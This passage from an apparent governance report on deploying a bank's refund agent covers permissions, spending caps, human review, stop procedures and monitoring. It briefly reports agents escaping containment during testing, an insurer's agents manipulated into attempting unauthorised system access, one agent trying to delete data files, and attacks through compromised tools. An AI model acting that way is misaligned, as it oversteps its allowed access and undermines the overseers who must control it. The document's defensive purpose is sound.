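The joint guidance illustrates common failures with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the power to approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions. In another, a support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up instead of having to ask again for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies propose a central service that checks identity and permission at every request.

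Permissions that look harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that can both read account histories and send email can send a customer's history to a stranger. A review that checks each permission separately will miss this. IMDA points to *taint tracing*, in which the organisation maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system. At the bank, this would mean tracing a customer's message to each tool whose inputs it can influence.

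Least privilege is hardest to apply to computer-use agents, which work a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Such an agent's one main tool lets it do anything a person can do with the same computer and browser, so a list of permitted tools restricts very little. The limits have to come from the account the agent logs in with and the sites its network connection can reach. If the bank replaced its refund tool with an agent that clicked through the staff payment screen, software could no longer compare the refund amount with 50 as easily as it does now.

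### Spending and rate limits

The €50 limit applies to each refund, and the €50,000 daily cap from the bank's tiering exercise applies to their total. At 20,000 conversations a day, or about 833 an hour, a broken agent that paid €50 in every conversation would reach the daily cap in 72 minutes. An additional cap of €5,000 an hour would stop it after 100 refunds, or about seven minutes. The bank might also limit each customer to €100 a month, to stop someone from collecting a refund every week with a new plausible complaint.

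IMDA recommends rate limits to prevent excessive tool use, and the six agencies recommend them to interrupt long-running tasks, but neither guide suggests figures. The agencies describe a group of AI agents that keep replanning and handing work to each other until they strain the system's resources. If a bank pays a laboratory for each use of a model, the same loop would run up a bill overnight, so the bank needs a spending limit on its model account as well as on its refund tool.

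One of IMDA's case studies describes a stricter version. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that limits which employee records it may use and how much it may transfer. The maximum transfer is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Setting a new ceiling for each run suits payroll because the company knows roughly what it will pay, while refunds vary more and need a looser ceiling.

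A common mistake is to let each copy of the agent keep its own total. If the bank runs ten copies side by side, a €50,000 daily cap then allows €500,000 in refunds. The refund tool should keep one total for all of them. Even a correct cap doesn't stop small wrongful refunds, so monitoring has to find those.

### Separated environments

The bank can keep the agent away from systems it does not need. A test copy works with invented customers and a refund tool that makes no payments. The live agent runs in its own part of the network and can reach only the model, the account-history service and the refund tool. The surrounding software writes the logs to a store that the agent cannot change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also recommend storing logs this way, along with separate domains for high-risk agents.

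Separating agents from each other and from other systems helps keep one failure from spreading. In the agencies' scenario of the support agent, the company has also installed a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not separated them well. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's case studies, guards against a similar problem by confining agents that come with purchased software to that software by default. This stops them from acting across the company's other systems, even if the vendor wants them to.

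In practice, separation tends to weaken over time because it is inconvenient. For example, a developer who cannot reproduce a fault with invented customer data might connect the test copy to the live database for an afternoon, and then nobody disconnects it. The rented model creates a more permanent gap, because every customer message has to go to the laboratory's servers, where the bank's network rules do not apply and the bank has to rely on its contract.

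Agents have also broken limits at organisations testing them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) responds to that problem with ten voluntary practices, including verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

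### Actions that cannot be undone

The bank can let the agent act and correct mistakes later if they are easy to reverse. Otherwise, a person should review the action first. The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies advise organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

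Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, set limits on its internal IT support agent according to the type of request. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

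It is less clear which of the refund agent's actions should need human approval. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, and the agent does both all day. If staff had to approve every message, the agent would save them little work. IMDA lists these actions only as possible checkpoints, and elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is the approach the bank has taken.

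The bank can also make an action easier to reverse. If the refund tool holds each payment for an hour before releasing it, staff can cancel a bad batch without asking any customer for money back. A message telling the customer that the refund is on its way is harder to take back, so the agent should say that the refund is pending. People usually misclassify actions because they overlook details like this. They label a refund "reversible" and forget what else happens alongside it.

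Agents also need a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA suggests denying the action by default if supervisors are unreachable, or if an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. How well people review the requests they do receive is a separate problem.

### The refund agent's permissions

Put together, the bank's settings could look like this. The figures are illustrative.

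| Action | Limit | Approval needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read account history | Logged-in customer only, last twelve months, no changes | None | Staff take over the chat |
| Answer questions about fees | Current fee schedule only | None | Link to the schedule, or staff |
| Refund up to €50 | €100 per customer per month; €5,000 an hour and €50,000 a day in total | None | Request goes to a staff queue |
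| Refund above €50 | Tool rejects it; agent may only pass on the case | A staff member decides and pays under their own login | No decision, no payment |
| Handle fraud, loan hardship or account closure | No tool available | Not available through the agent | Transfer to a specialist |
| Change its own limits or permissions | No access | System owner, outside the chat | Existing limits stay in force |

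On a strict reading of the joint guidance, the bank should not run this agent at all. The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and account histories are sensitive. Nineteen days after they published that advice, IMDA issued the revised framework, which includes Terminal 3's agent for paying salaries. Terminal 3 keeps names, salaries and bank details in secure hardware, and the agent sees only reference numbers. IMDA's position seems closer to what companies actually do, and IMDA usefully explains how to do it. But the agencies' caution is a fair warning about the controls, because they say that the security tools for agents have gaps and the relevant standards are immature.

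### Finished guidance and drafts

Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies and updated it on 5 June. These revisions added most of the case studies and the advice on choosing between rules in software and instructions in prompts. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. For a fuller list of technical controls, IMDA refers readers to an addendum from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which it still cites as a draft.

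The joint guidance is finished too. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency among its authors, announced its release on 1 May.

NIST is further behind on agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. The project should produce a practice guide with worked examples on commercial technology, according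 to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. Staff have meanwhile published blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October (Booth, 2026).

NIST's other project would probably be more useful to the bank's security team. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an *overlay* adapts it to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents might specify what the catalogue's general control on least privilege means for an agent's tools. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project to use the term super intelligence. As of that date, NIST's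 *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

| Guidance | Status | What a deployer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies | Finished, May 2026 | Detailed recommendations on identity, access and isolation |
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Published; IMDA keeps revising it | Limits, approval checkpoints and company examples |
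| NIST on access tokens | Finished, September 2026 | Protection of tokens from misuse |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Incident practices, mainly for developers and testers |
| NCCoE on agent identity | Concept paper, comments open | No practice guide yet |
| NIST overlays for agents | Planned | No draft yet |

### Identifying agents across organisations

The refund agent's inventory entry prohibits use by other companies' software agents, but the bank has no dependable way to enforce this. If a customer gives a shopping assistant their password, the assistant's login looks to the bank like the customer's.

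Existing credentials suit either people or fixed software. A login for people is designed for a single, unique individual. A credential for software usually carries a fixed set of permissions, which works for a program that does the same thing every month, such as payroll. An agent may act for several people with different rights, and the access it needs can change from one task to the next. IMDA acknowledges both gaps. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

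An agent's authority is harder to check when agents call other agents. For example, a customer might ask a shopping assistant to sort out a disputed charge, and the assistant might pass the job to the merchant's agent, which then contacts the bank. The bank can check the merchant's credential, which proves that the request comes from the merchant, but not that the customer wanted this charge refunded or that the assistant had any authority to pass the job on. To confirm those, the bank would need a verifiable record of every handover, with the permitted action and an expiry time, and a guarantee that no agent along the way had widened the permission.

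Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST wants to adapt existing protocols rather than invent new ones, and to make an agent's actions traceable to the person who delegated the authority. The candidates include OAuth, which lets a customer give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect, which lets a service confirm who has logged in. These already work well when one person authorises one application. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which draws on a blog post by the identity vendor WorkOS, describes delegation over several steps as the hard problem that is still unsolved.

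The finished guides give partial and slightly different answers. IMDA advises that authorisations should generally not be transferable. The six agencies allow delegation if it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Under IMDA's rule, an agent that splits its work among sub-agents would need a new authorisation for each one, which is safer but cumbersome. Neither rule helps much when the chain of grants starts in another company's registry.

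There is no agreement on what should count as one agent. The bank may run 200 copies of the refund agent at noon and 20 at midnight, all on the same model. One shared identity would hide which copy made a payment, while separate identities would fill the registry with entries that last a few minutes. If the laboratory updates the model, the behaviour may change while the name stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want cryptographic proof that agents are running the expected, unmodified code. The bank can arrange this for its own software but not for a model on somebody else's servers.

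Until a standard exists, the bank can treat every chat message as an unverified request from the logged-in customer, whether a person or a program typed it. The refund tool will apply the same €50 limit and monthly total either way.

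## Human review and the power to stop a system

The limits on the refund agent mean that a staff member has to decide on refunds the agent is not allowed to pay, and someone has to notice when the agent goes wrong and switch it off. Most guidance on deployed AI calls these jobs *human oversight*, and is clearer about who should do them than about how well people can do them.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

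The EU AI Act splits the duty between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider builds in some measures and specifies others for the deployer to put in place, depending on the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

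- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies in its operation
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For the bank's credit-scoring model, this could mean a screen that shows the loan officer which facts lowered an applicant's score, a button for overruling the score, and a switch that sends all applications to manual assessment.

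Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority is probably the easiest of these to grant in name only. If a loan officer has to justify in writing every decision to override the system's score, but no decision to accept it, the officer will soon learn to accept the score.

The Act does not specify how many cases one person may review or how many errors they should catch. It comes closest to setting out a review method in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

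These duties start in December 2027 for the credit-scoring model and do not cover the refund agent. But EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A loan officer who always follows the score therefore gives the bank little legal protection.

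### In the loop, on the loop and other arrangements

The OCC's framework for examiners distinguishes two arrangements. As Morrison Foerster summarise it, a *human in the loop* reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* actively monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. A bank may choose between them according to the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes. (The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.)

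The refund agent's supervisors are on the loop for refunds up to €50. In practice, they can intervene only to a limited extent because the agent holds about 833 conversations an hour. A supervisor who reads one conversation a minute sees 7% of them. She can stop the agent if many refunds go wrong at once, but will miss most individual mistakes.

Article 14 and the OCC's non-binding framework both tie the amount of oversight to risk and autonomy, and both call for people who can intervene. The Act identifies automation bias as a danger. The OCC's framework lists the volume of actions as a factor, which Article 14 does not. For an agent, volume may well determine whether review is possible at all.

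The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, consulted on its own practices for AI in June 2026. According to *AI in financial services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the draft identified six forms of human oversight. They range from people approving every decision, through people handling only exceptions, to high-level command, and also include kill switches and ways for people to contest an AI-driven output. The FSB suggested that a board might prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas, and that all staff should learn to recognise over-reliance on AI.

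The final version appeared on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that this version calls for human supervision in proportion to an application's risks, complexity and autonomy. The practices are voluntary.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Much of the best evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases with known answers.

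In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists did not read the same cases unaided, so harder cases could explain part of the gap, but a drop this large is hard to explain that way.

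Training does not remove the problem. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult error-free advice from a language model, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, but these physicians had far more preparation than a bank is likely to give the staff who approve refunds.

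Errors were common in both experiments but should be rare in a working system, which probably makes them harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a refund request is a different task, so the exact figures will not carry over, but a reviewer who has approved 500 good requests in a row is in a similar position.

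Even an attentive reviewer can make results worse by overruling a system that was right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, there will be more tasks where the AI is better.

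The way the bank presents a request can help reviewers avoid relying too much on the agent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by making them decide before they see it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the advice, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The bank could show its reviewers the conversation and the refund policy first, and reveal the agent's proposal only after they have chosen an amount, though every request would then take longer to review.

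### How often people approve what agents propose

The figures on agents come mostly from software development. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate does not show whether users read the requests, because careful users would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. The number of harmful requests users approved would help show whether they were reviewing requests carefully or approving them out of habit.

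Another Anthropic publication from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is more informative because it tracks behaviour as users gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", approving fewer actions and interrupting more.

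That may be sensible for a programmer who watches one agent and can restore yesterday's code, but a bank employee with a queue of payments from many agents has neither advantage. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in showing that people can supervise the agent with fewer approvals.

### The workload of 10,000 approvals a day

Suppose the bank's agents together propose 10,000 actions a day and a person must approve each one. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours. A reviewer who works six effective hours a day can handle 720 actions, so the bank needs 14 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

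A reviewer can check an amount against a limit in thirty seconds, but can hardly read a conversation and compare it with the refund policy in that time. If each review takes two minutes, the work takes 333 hours and requires 56 reviewers.

Requests also arrive unevenly. If the 14 reviewers work in two shifts to cover a twelve-hour day, the seven on duty can clear 840 requests an hour. If 1,500 requests arrive in an hour, 660 people are left waiting, and the quickest way for reviewers to shorten the queue is to read less of each request.

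If one action in a thousand is wrong, the reviewers receive ten wrong actions a day. With 14 reviewers, each sees a wrong action less than once a day, among 720 requests. People search worst when the thing they are looking for is rare, as it is here.

The bank can reduce the work by reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards, or by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions in its study of agent autonomy to be irreversible. The share is likely higher at banks, because they make payments. The table assumes that 5% of actions are irreversible and that the bank reviews a 5% sample.

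| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Time for each | Hours | Reviewers | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything quickly | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 | 14 | Careful reading |
| Approve everything carefully | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 333 | 56 | Most of the savings from using agents |
| Random sample afterwards | 500 | 30 seconds | 4.2 | 1 | Any chance to prevent a mistake |
| Approve irreversible actions only | 500 | 30 seconds | 4.2 | 1 | Sight of the reversible 95% |
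| Irreversible actions plus a sample of the rest | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 | 6 | Prevention of reversible mistakes |

Reviewers who check only a sample of actions will often miss individual errors. If a system takes ten wrong actions a day, there is a 60% chance that a 5% sample contains none of them. Sampling reveals a general failure much more reliably. If a bad update makes 5% of actions wrong, the day's sample will include about 25 wrong actions, and the reviewer should notice the problem well before the end of the shift.

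Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions focuses review where mistakes do the most harm, but it depends on the bank having classified its actions correctly. It also lets small wrongful refunds accumulate, because they count as reversible even though the bank will never reclaim them in practice.

The option in the last row seems the best use of staff. It needs fewer than half as many reviewers as approving everything quickly, and gives them four times as long for each case. The bank can also use another AI model to choose which cases they see, but that model then needs checking too.

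Whichever arrangement the bank picks, it can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong requests among the real ones. Airport scanners similarly insert images of fake weapons into pictures of luggage. If reviewers approve six of twenty planted requests, the approval step misses roughly 30% of that kind of error. Planting requests also makes errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The refund tool must reject the planted requests even when a reviewer approves them.

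### Regulators' doubts and the case for keeping reviewers

In May 2026, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. The regulators warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before the technology arrived. (Another copy of *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, in place of the FSB.)

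For the refund agent, this would mean making one executive responsible for the refund policy, the agent, its limits, the reviewers and the complaints. She could notice that refunds had doubled in a week and change the policy or the tool. A reviewer sees one request at a time and can only approve or reject it.

Academic critics go further. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A reviewer who approves 720 refunds a day fits that description well, since the record will show her name beside any that turn out to be fraudulent.

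There is still a good case for human reviewers in some places. The experiments show that people miss many machine errors but catch some, and when an action is irreversible, even an unreliable reviewer can be worth having. DIGIT describes a large life insurance company in the FSB's report. During testing, the company found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A person who had to approve deletions would have had a fair chance of stopping this, because such requests should be rare and look unusual.

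People may also know things the agent does not, such as a branch closure that explains a burst of complaints. The bank can use their disagreements with the agent to find where its policy is unclear. A customer who contests a decision also needs somebody with the power to change it.

So the regulators' objection is strongest when human review is the only safeguard or is applied to every action. An accountable executive would probably still want people to approve large or irreversible payments, but she would have less reason to believe that those approvals make the other 9,500 actions safe.

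### Stopping the agent

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A bank likewise needs to be able to suspend any agent that moves money.

The bank first has to decide who may order a stop. A reviewer who sees twenty clearly wrong refunds at 2 a.m. should not have to wake a director to get the agent stopped. It makes sense to let any supervisor on duty stop the agent without permission, and to require the system owner's approval to restart it. A mistaken stop means a few hours of slow service, and staff who fear blame for one will wait too long to stop the agent.

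How much to switch off depends on the fault. The bank can revoke the agent's credential for the refund tool, so that the agent can still answer questions but cannot issue refunds. It can also close the chat to new customers or shut down every copy of the agent. Like the €50 limit, the stop has to work from outside the model, because the model could fail to follow an instruction. If a vendor runs the system, the bank may not be able to take all of these steps itself. The FSB advised firms with limited access to a vendor's configuration to secure timely information and compensating controls by contract.

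Revoking the agent's credential can leave tasks unfinished. Some customers may be in the middle of a conversation, others may be waiting for a promised refund that the tool is holding for an hour, and a few payments may have gone out without the agent recording them. The bank should freeze the held refunds, tell those customers about the delay, and compare the agent's records with the payment system's. Each refund also needs a unique reference number so that the tool rejects any second attempt after the agent restarts. Otherwise, the bank could pay the same customers twice.

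The bank also needs a manual process for when the agent is stopped. If staff took over all 20,000 daily conversations at ten minutes each, the bank would need about 556 people. It does not have them, because it brought in the agent to save that work. But it could have staff handle only refunds. If 1,000 customers a day ask for a refund and each case takes five minutes, 14 people can cover them, while a fixed page answers common questions about fees. The bank has to decide in advance which 14 people will do this and what work they will drop.

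Staff who take over when a system is stopped also have to remember how to do the work. The FSB lists the deskilling of staff among the risks of AI, and there is some evidence for it from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of cases before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the fall. Even so, a bank whose staff have not decided a refund for a year should expect them to be slower and less accurate on the first day they have to do it again.

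The bank can find these problems with little disruption by rehearsing a stop. On a quiet afternoon, a supervisor orders a real stop without warning the team. Someone times how long the last payment takes to leave, staff work the refund queue by hand for two hours, and the owner restarts the agent and looks for missing or duplicate refunds. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework covers such tests: for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, continue service and recover. The tests can include outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels.

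How quickly someone stops the agent matters less if the €5,000 hourly cap works, because the agent can then lose only about €15,000 in three hours.

An improvised fix can make a fault worse. On 1 August 2012, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from seven servers. The new code was working correctly on those servers, and removing it caused them to send more unintended orders.

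### What bank supervisors ask about shutdown

In 2026, US examiners began asking whether banks can shut AI systems down if necessary. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of 12 June based on unnamed sources, describes detailed questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve during routine examinations. Examiners also asked what contingency plans banks have for AI failures and whether systems can reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Tolomia (2026) adds, from the same Reuters report, that AI now comes up in every routine examination, in writing as well as in person. The agencies treated the exercise mainly as fact-finding and had not mandated any practices.

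Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October US regulators were also asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

A bank can answer "yes" to the examiners' question about shutdown just because someone knows which server to turn off. A better answer would include the date of the last rehearsal, how many minutes it took to stop payments, and how many customers staff served by hand in the meantime. None of the reported questions requires those details, though an examiner could easily ask for them.

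The Bank of England has also considered ways to stop AI systems across more than one firm. In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that it was looking at kill switches for trading. On 30 September, Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation. Unlike stopping the refund agent, halting trading systems at many firms at once would remove buyers and sellers together, and no bank has enough human traders left to replace them.

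## Measuring whether a system still works

A supervisor can stop the refund agent only once someone notices that it is going wrong. Twenty absurd refunds in one night are easy to notice, but nobody will notice the share of wrongful refunds rising slowly from 2% to 3% without measuring it.

The fullest official account of how organisations measure deployed AI is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4. It mainly describes what those organisations find difficult.

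### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues collected 87 papers and sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these kinds to the refund agent.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example for the refund agent |
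|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that break bank policy |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and get good output? | Share of customers who come back with the same question |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to talk the agent out of its instructions |
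| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of chats that disclose the use of AI |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Whether some groups get fewer valid refunds |

Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Some had no plan for what to do when monitoring found an anomaly. Each use also tends to need its own metrics (a bank can't judge its complaint sorter by the share of wrongful refunds, for example), which makes shared tools hard to build.

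People mostly knew what they wanted to find out about functionality but lacked a way to do it. They had no agreed baselines (the performance measured at launch) or thresholds (the deviation from the baseline that triggers action). Often they also had no correct answers to compare outputs with.

Incentives make this worse. Participants mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data is easy to get, and *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the bank rewards its chat team for short conversations, the agent will probably close conversations before solving the problem.

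The evidence is qualitative, consisting of notes on what invited people said and excerpts from papers no later than June 2025. It cannot show how common each problem is, and it predates the agents that banks use now. Rao and colleagues set out to record problems and do not prescribe solutions, so AI 800-4 gives a bank a good list of questions but does not specify what sample size to use.

NIST has since done some work on methods. In August it released a draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection among the activities for future work.

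### What Article 72 requires of a monitoring plan

The EU AI Act prescribes monitoring only in outline. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must set up a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the performance data collected from deployers or other sources must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

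Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the bank's credit-scoring model, this could matter if a fraud model screens applications first, because a stricter fraud model would change which applicants get scored. Banks may build the Article 72 elements into monitoring they already do under financial services law, provided the protection is equivalent.

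The Act originally required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements it had to include (*Chapter IX*, a copy of the relevant chapter that shows the old and new wording together). In May 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* observed that little was known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations. In July, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt the implementing act. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

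In the recitals to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the legislators argue that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers can now tailor monitoring to their organisation. This is reasonable, since one template for both credit models and medical scanners would have to be vague. But the new deadline is nineteen months later than the old one and only three months before the high-risk duties start for Annex III systems, so a provider that wants a year of baseline data has to start collecting it before the guidance exists.

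A template may not settle the hardest questions. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how confident a provider must be that a system complies, how long a claim of compliance stays valid, or what fraction of certified systems is allowed to turn out unacceptable. Without those figures, two providers could draw opposite conclusions about compliance from the same data.

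In the meantime, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions that a provider could use to outline the plan. To answer them, the provider describes the plan and justifies its metrics, frequency and human involvement. The provider also explains how the plan detects drift, declining performance and new risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, how results lead to corrective action, and how feedback from deployers and users reaches the people who evaluate the system. The questions come from work on recruitment, but nearly all of them would suit a credit model too.

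### Choosing a metric, a baseline, a threshold and a person

The bank could measure the share of the agent's refunds that its written refund policy does not allow. It also needs to measure how often the agent refuses valid claims, because an agent that refused every claim would score perfectly on the first metric.

The bank then measures a baseline. Suppose staff grade 400 randomly chosen refunds in each of the first four weeks and find that 32 of the 1,600 were wrongful. The baseline is 2%, which fits the earlier assumption of about 20 wrongful refunds a day if the agent pays roughly 1,000 refunds a day.

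The threshold is the easiest part to misjudge. Under the rule suggested earlier, the agent could no longer pay refunds without approval if more than eight of the week's sample of 400 violated the policy. But a 2% error rate produces eight violations on average, so an agent with that rate would exceed the limit by chance in about two weeks out of five. A limit of fourteen would cause far fewer false alarms but would take longer to detect a real rise in errors.

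| True share of wrongful refunds | Chance of an alarm at more than 8 in 400 | Chance of an alarm at more than 14 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 41% | 2% |
| 3% | 85% | 23% |
| 4% | 98% | 64% |
| 6% | Over 99% | 98% |

No limit fixes this completely, because a sample of 400 is too small to tell 2% from 3% reliably in one week. The bank can use both limits. If it finds between nine and fourteen wrongful refunds, staff grade another 400. If it finds more than fourteen, the agent needs approval for every refund until someone has found the cause. A false alarm at the lower limit then leads only to extra grading, which takes about 27 hours of work if two people each spend two minutes on every refund.

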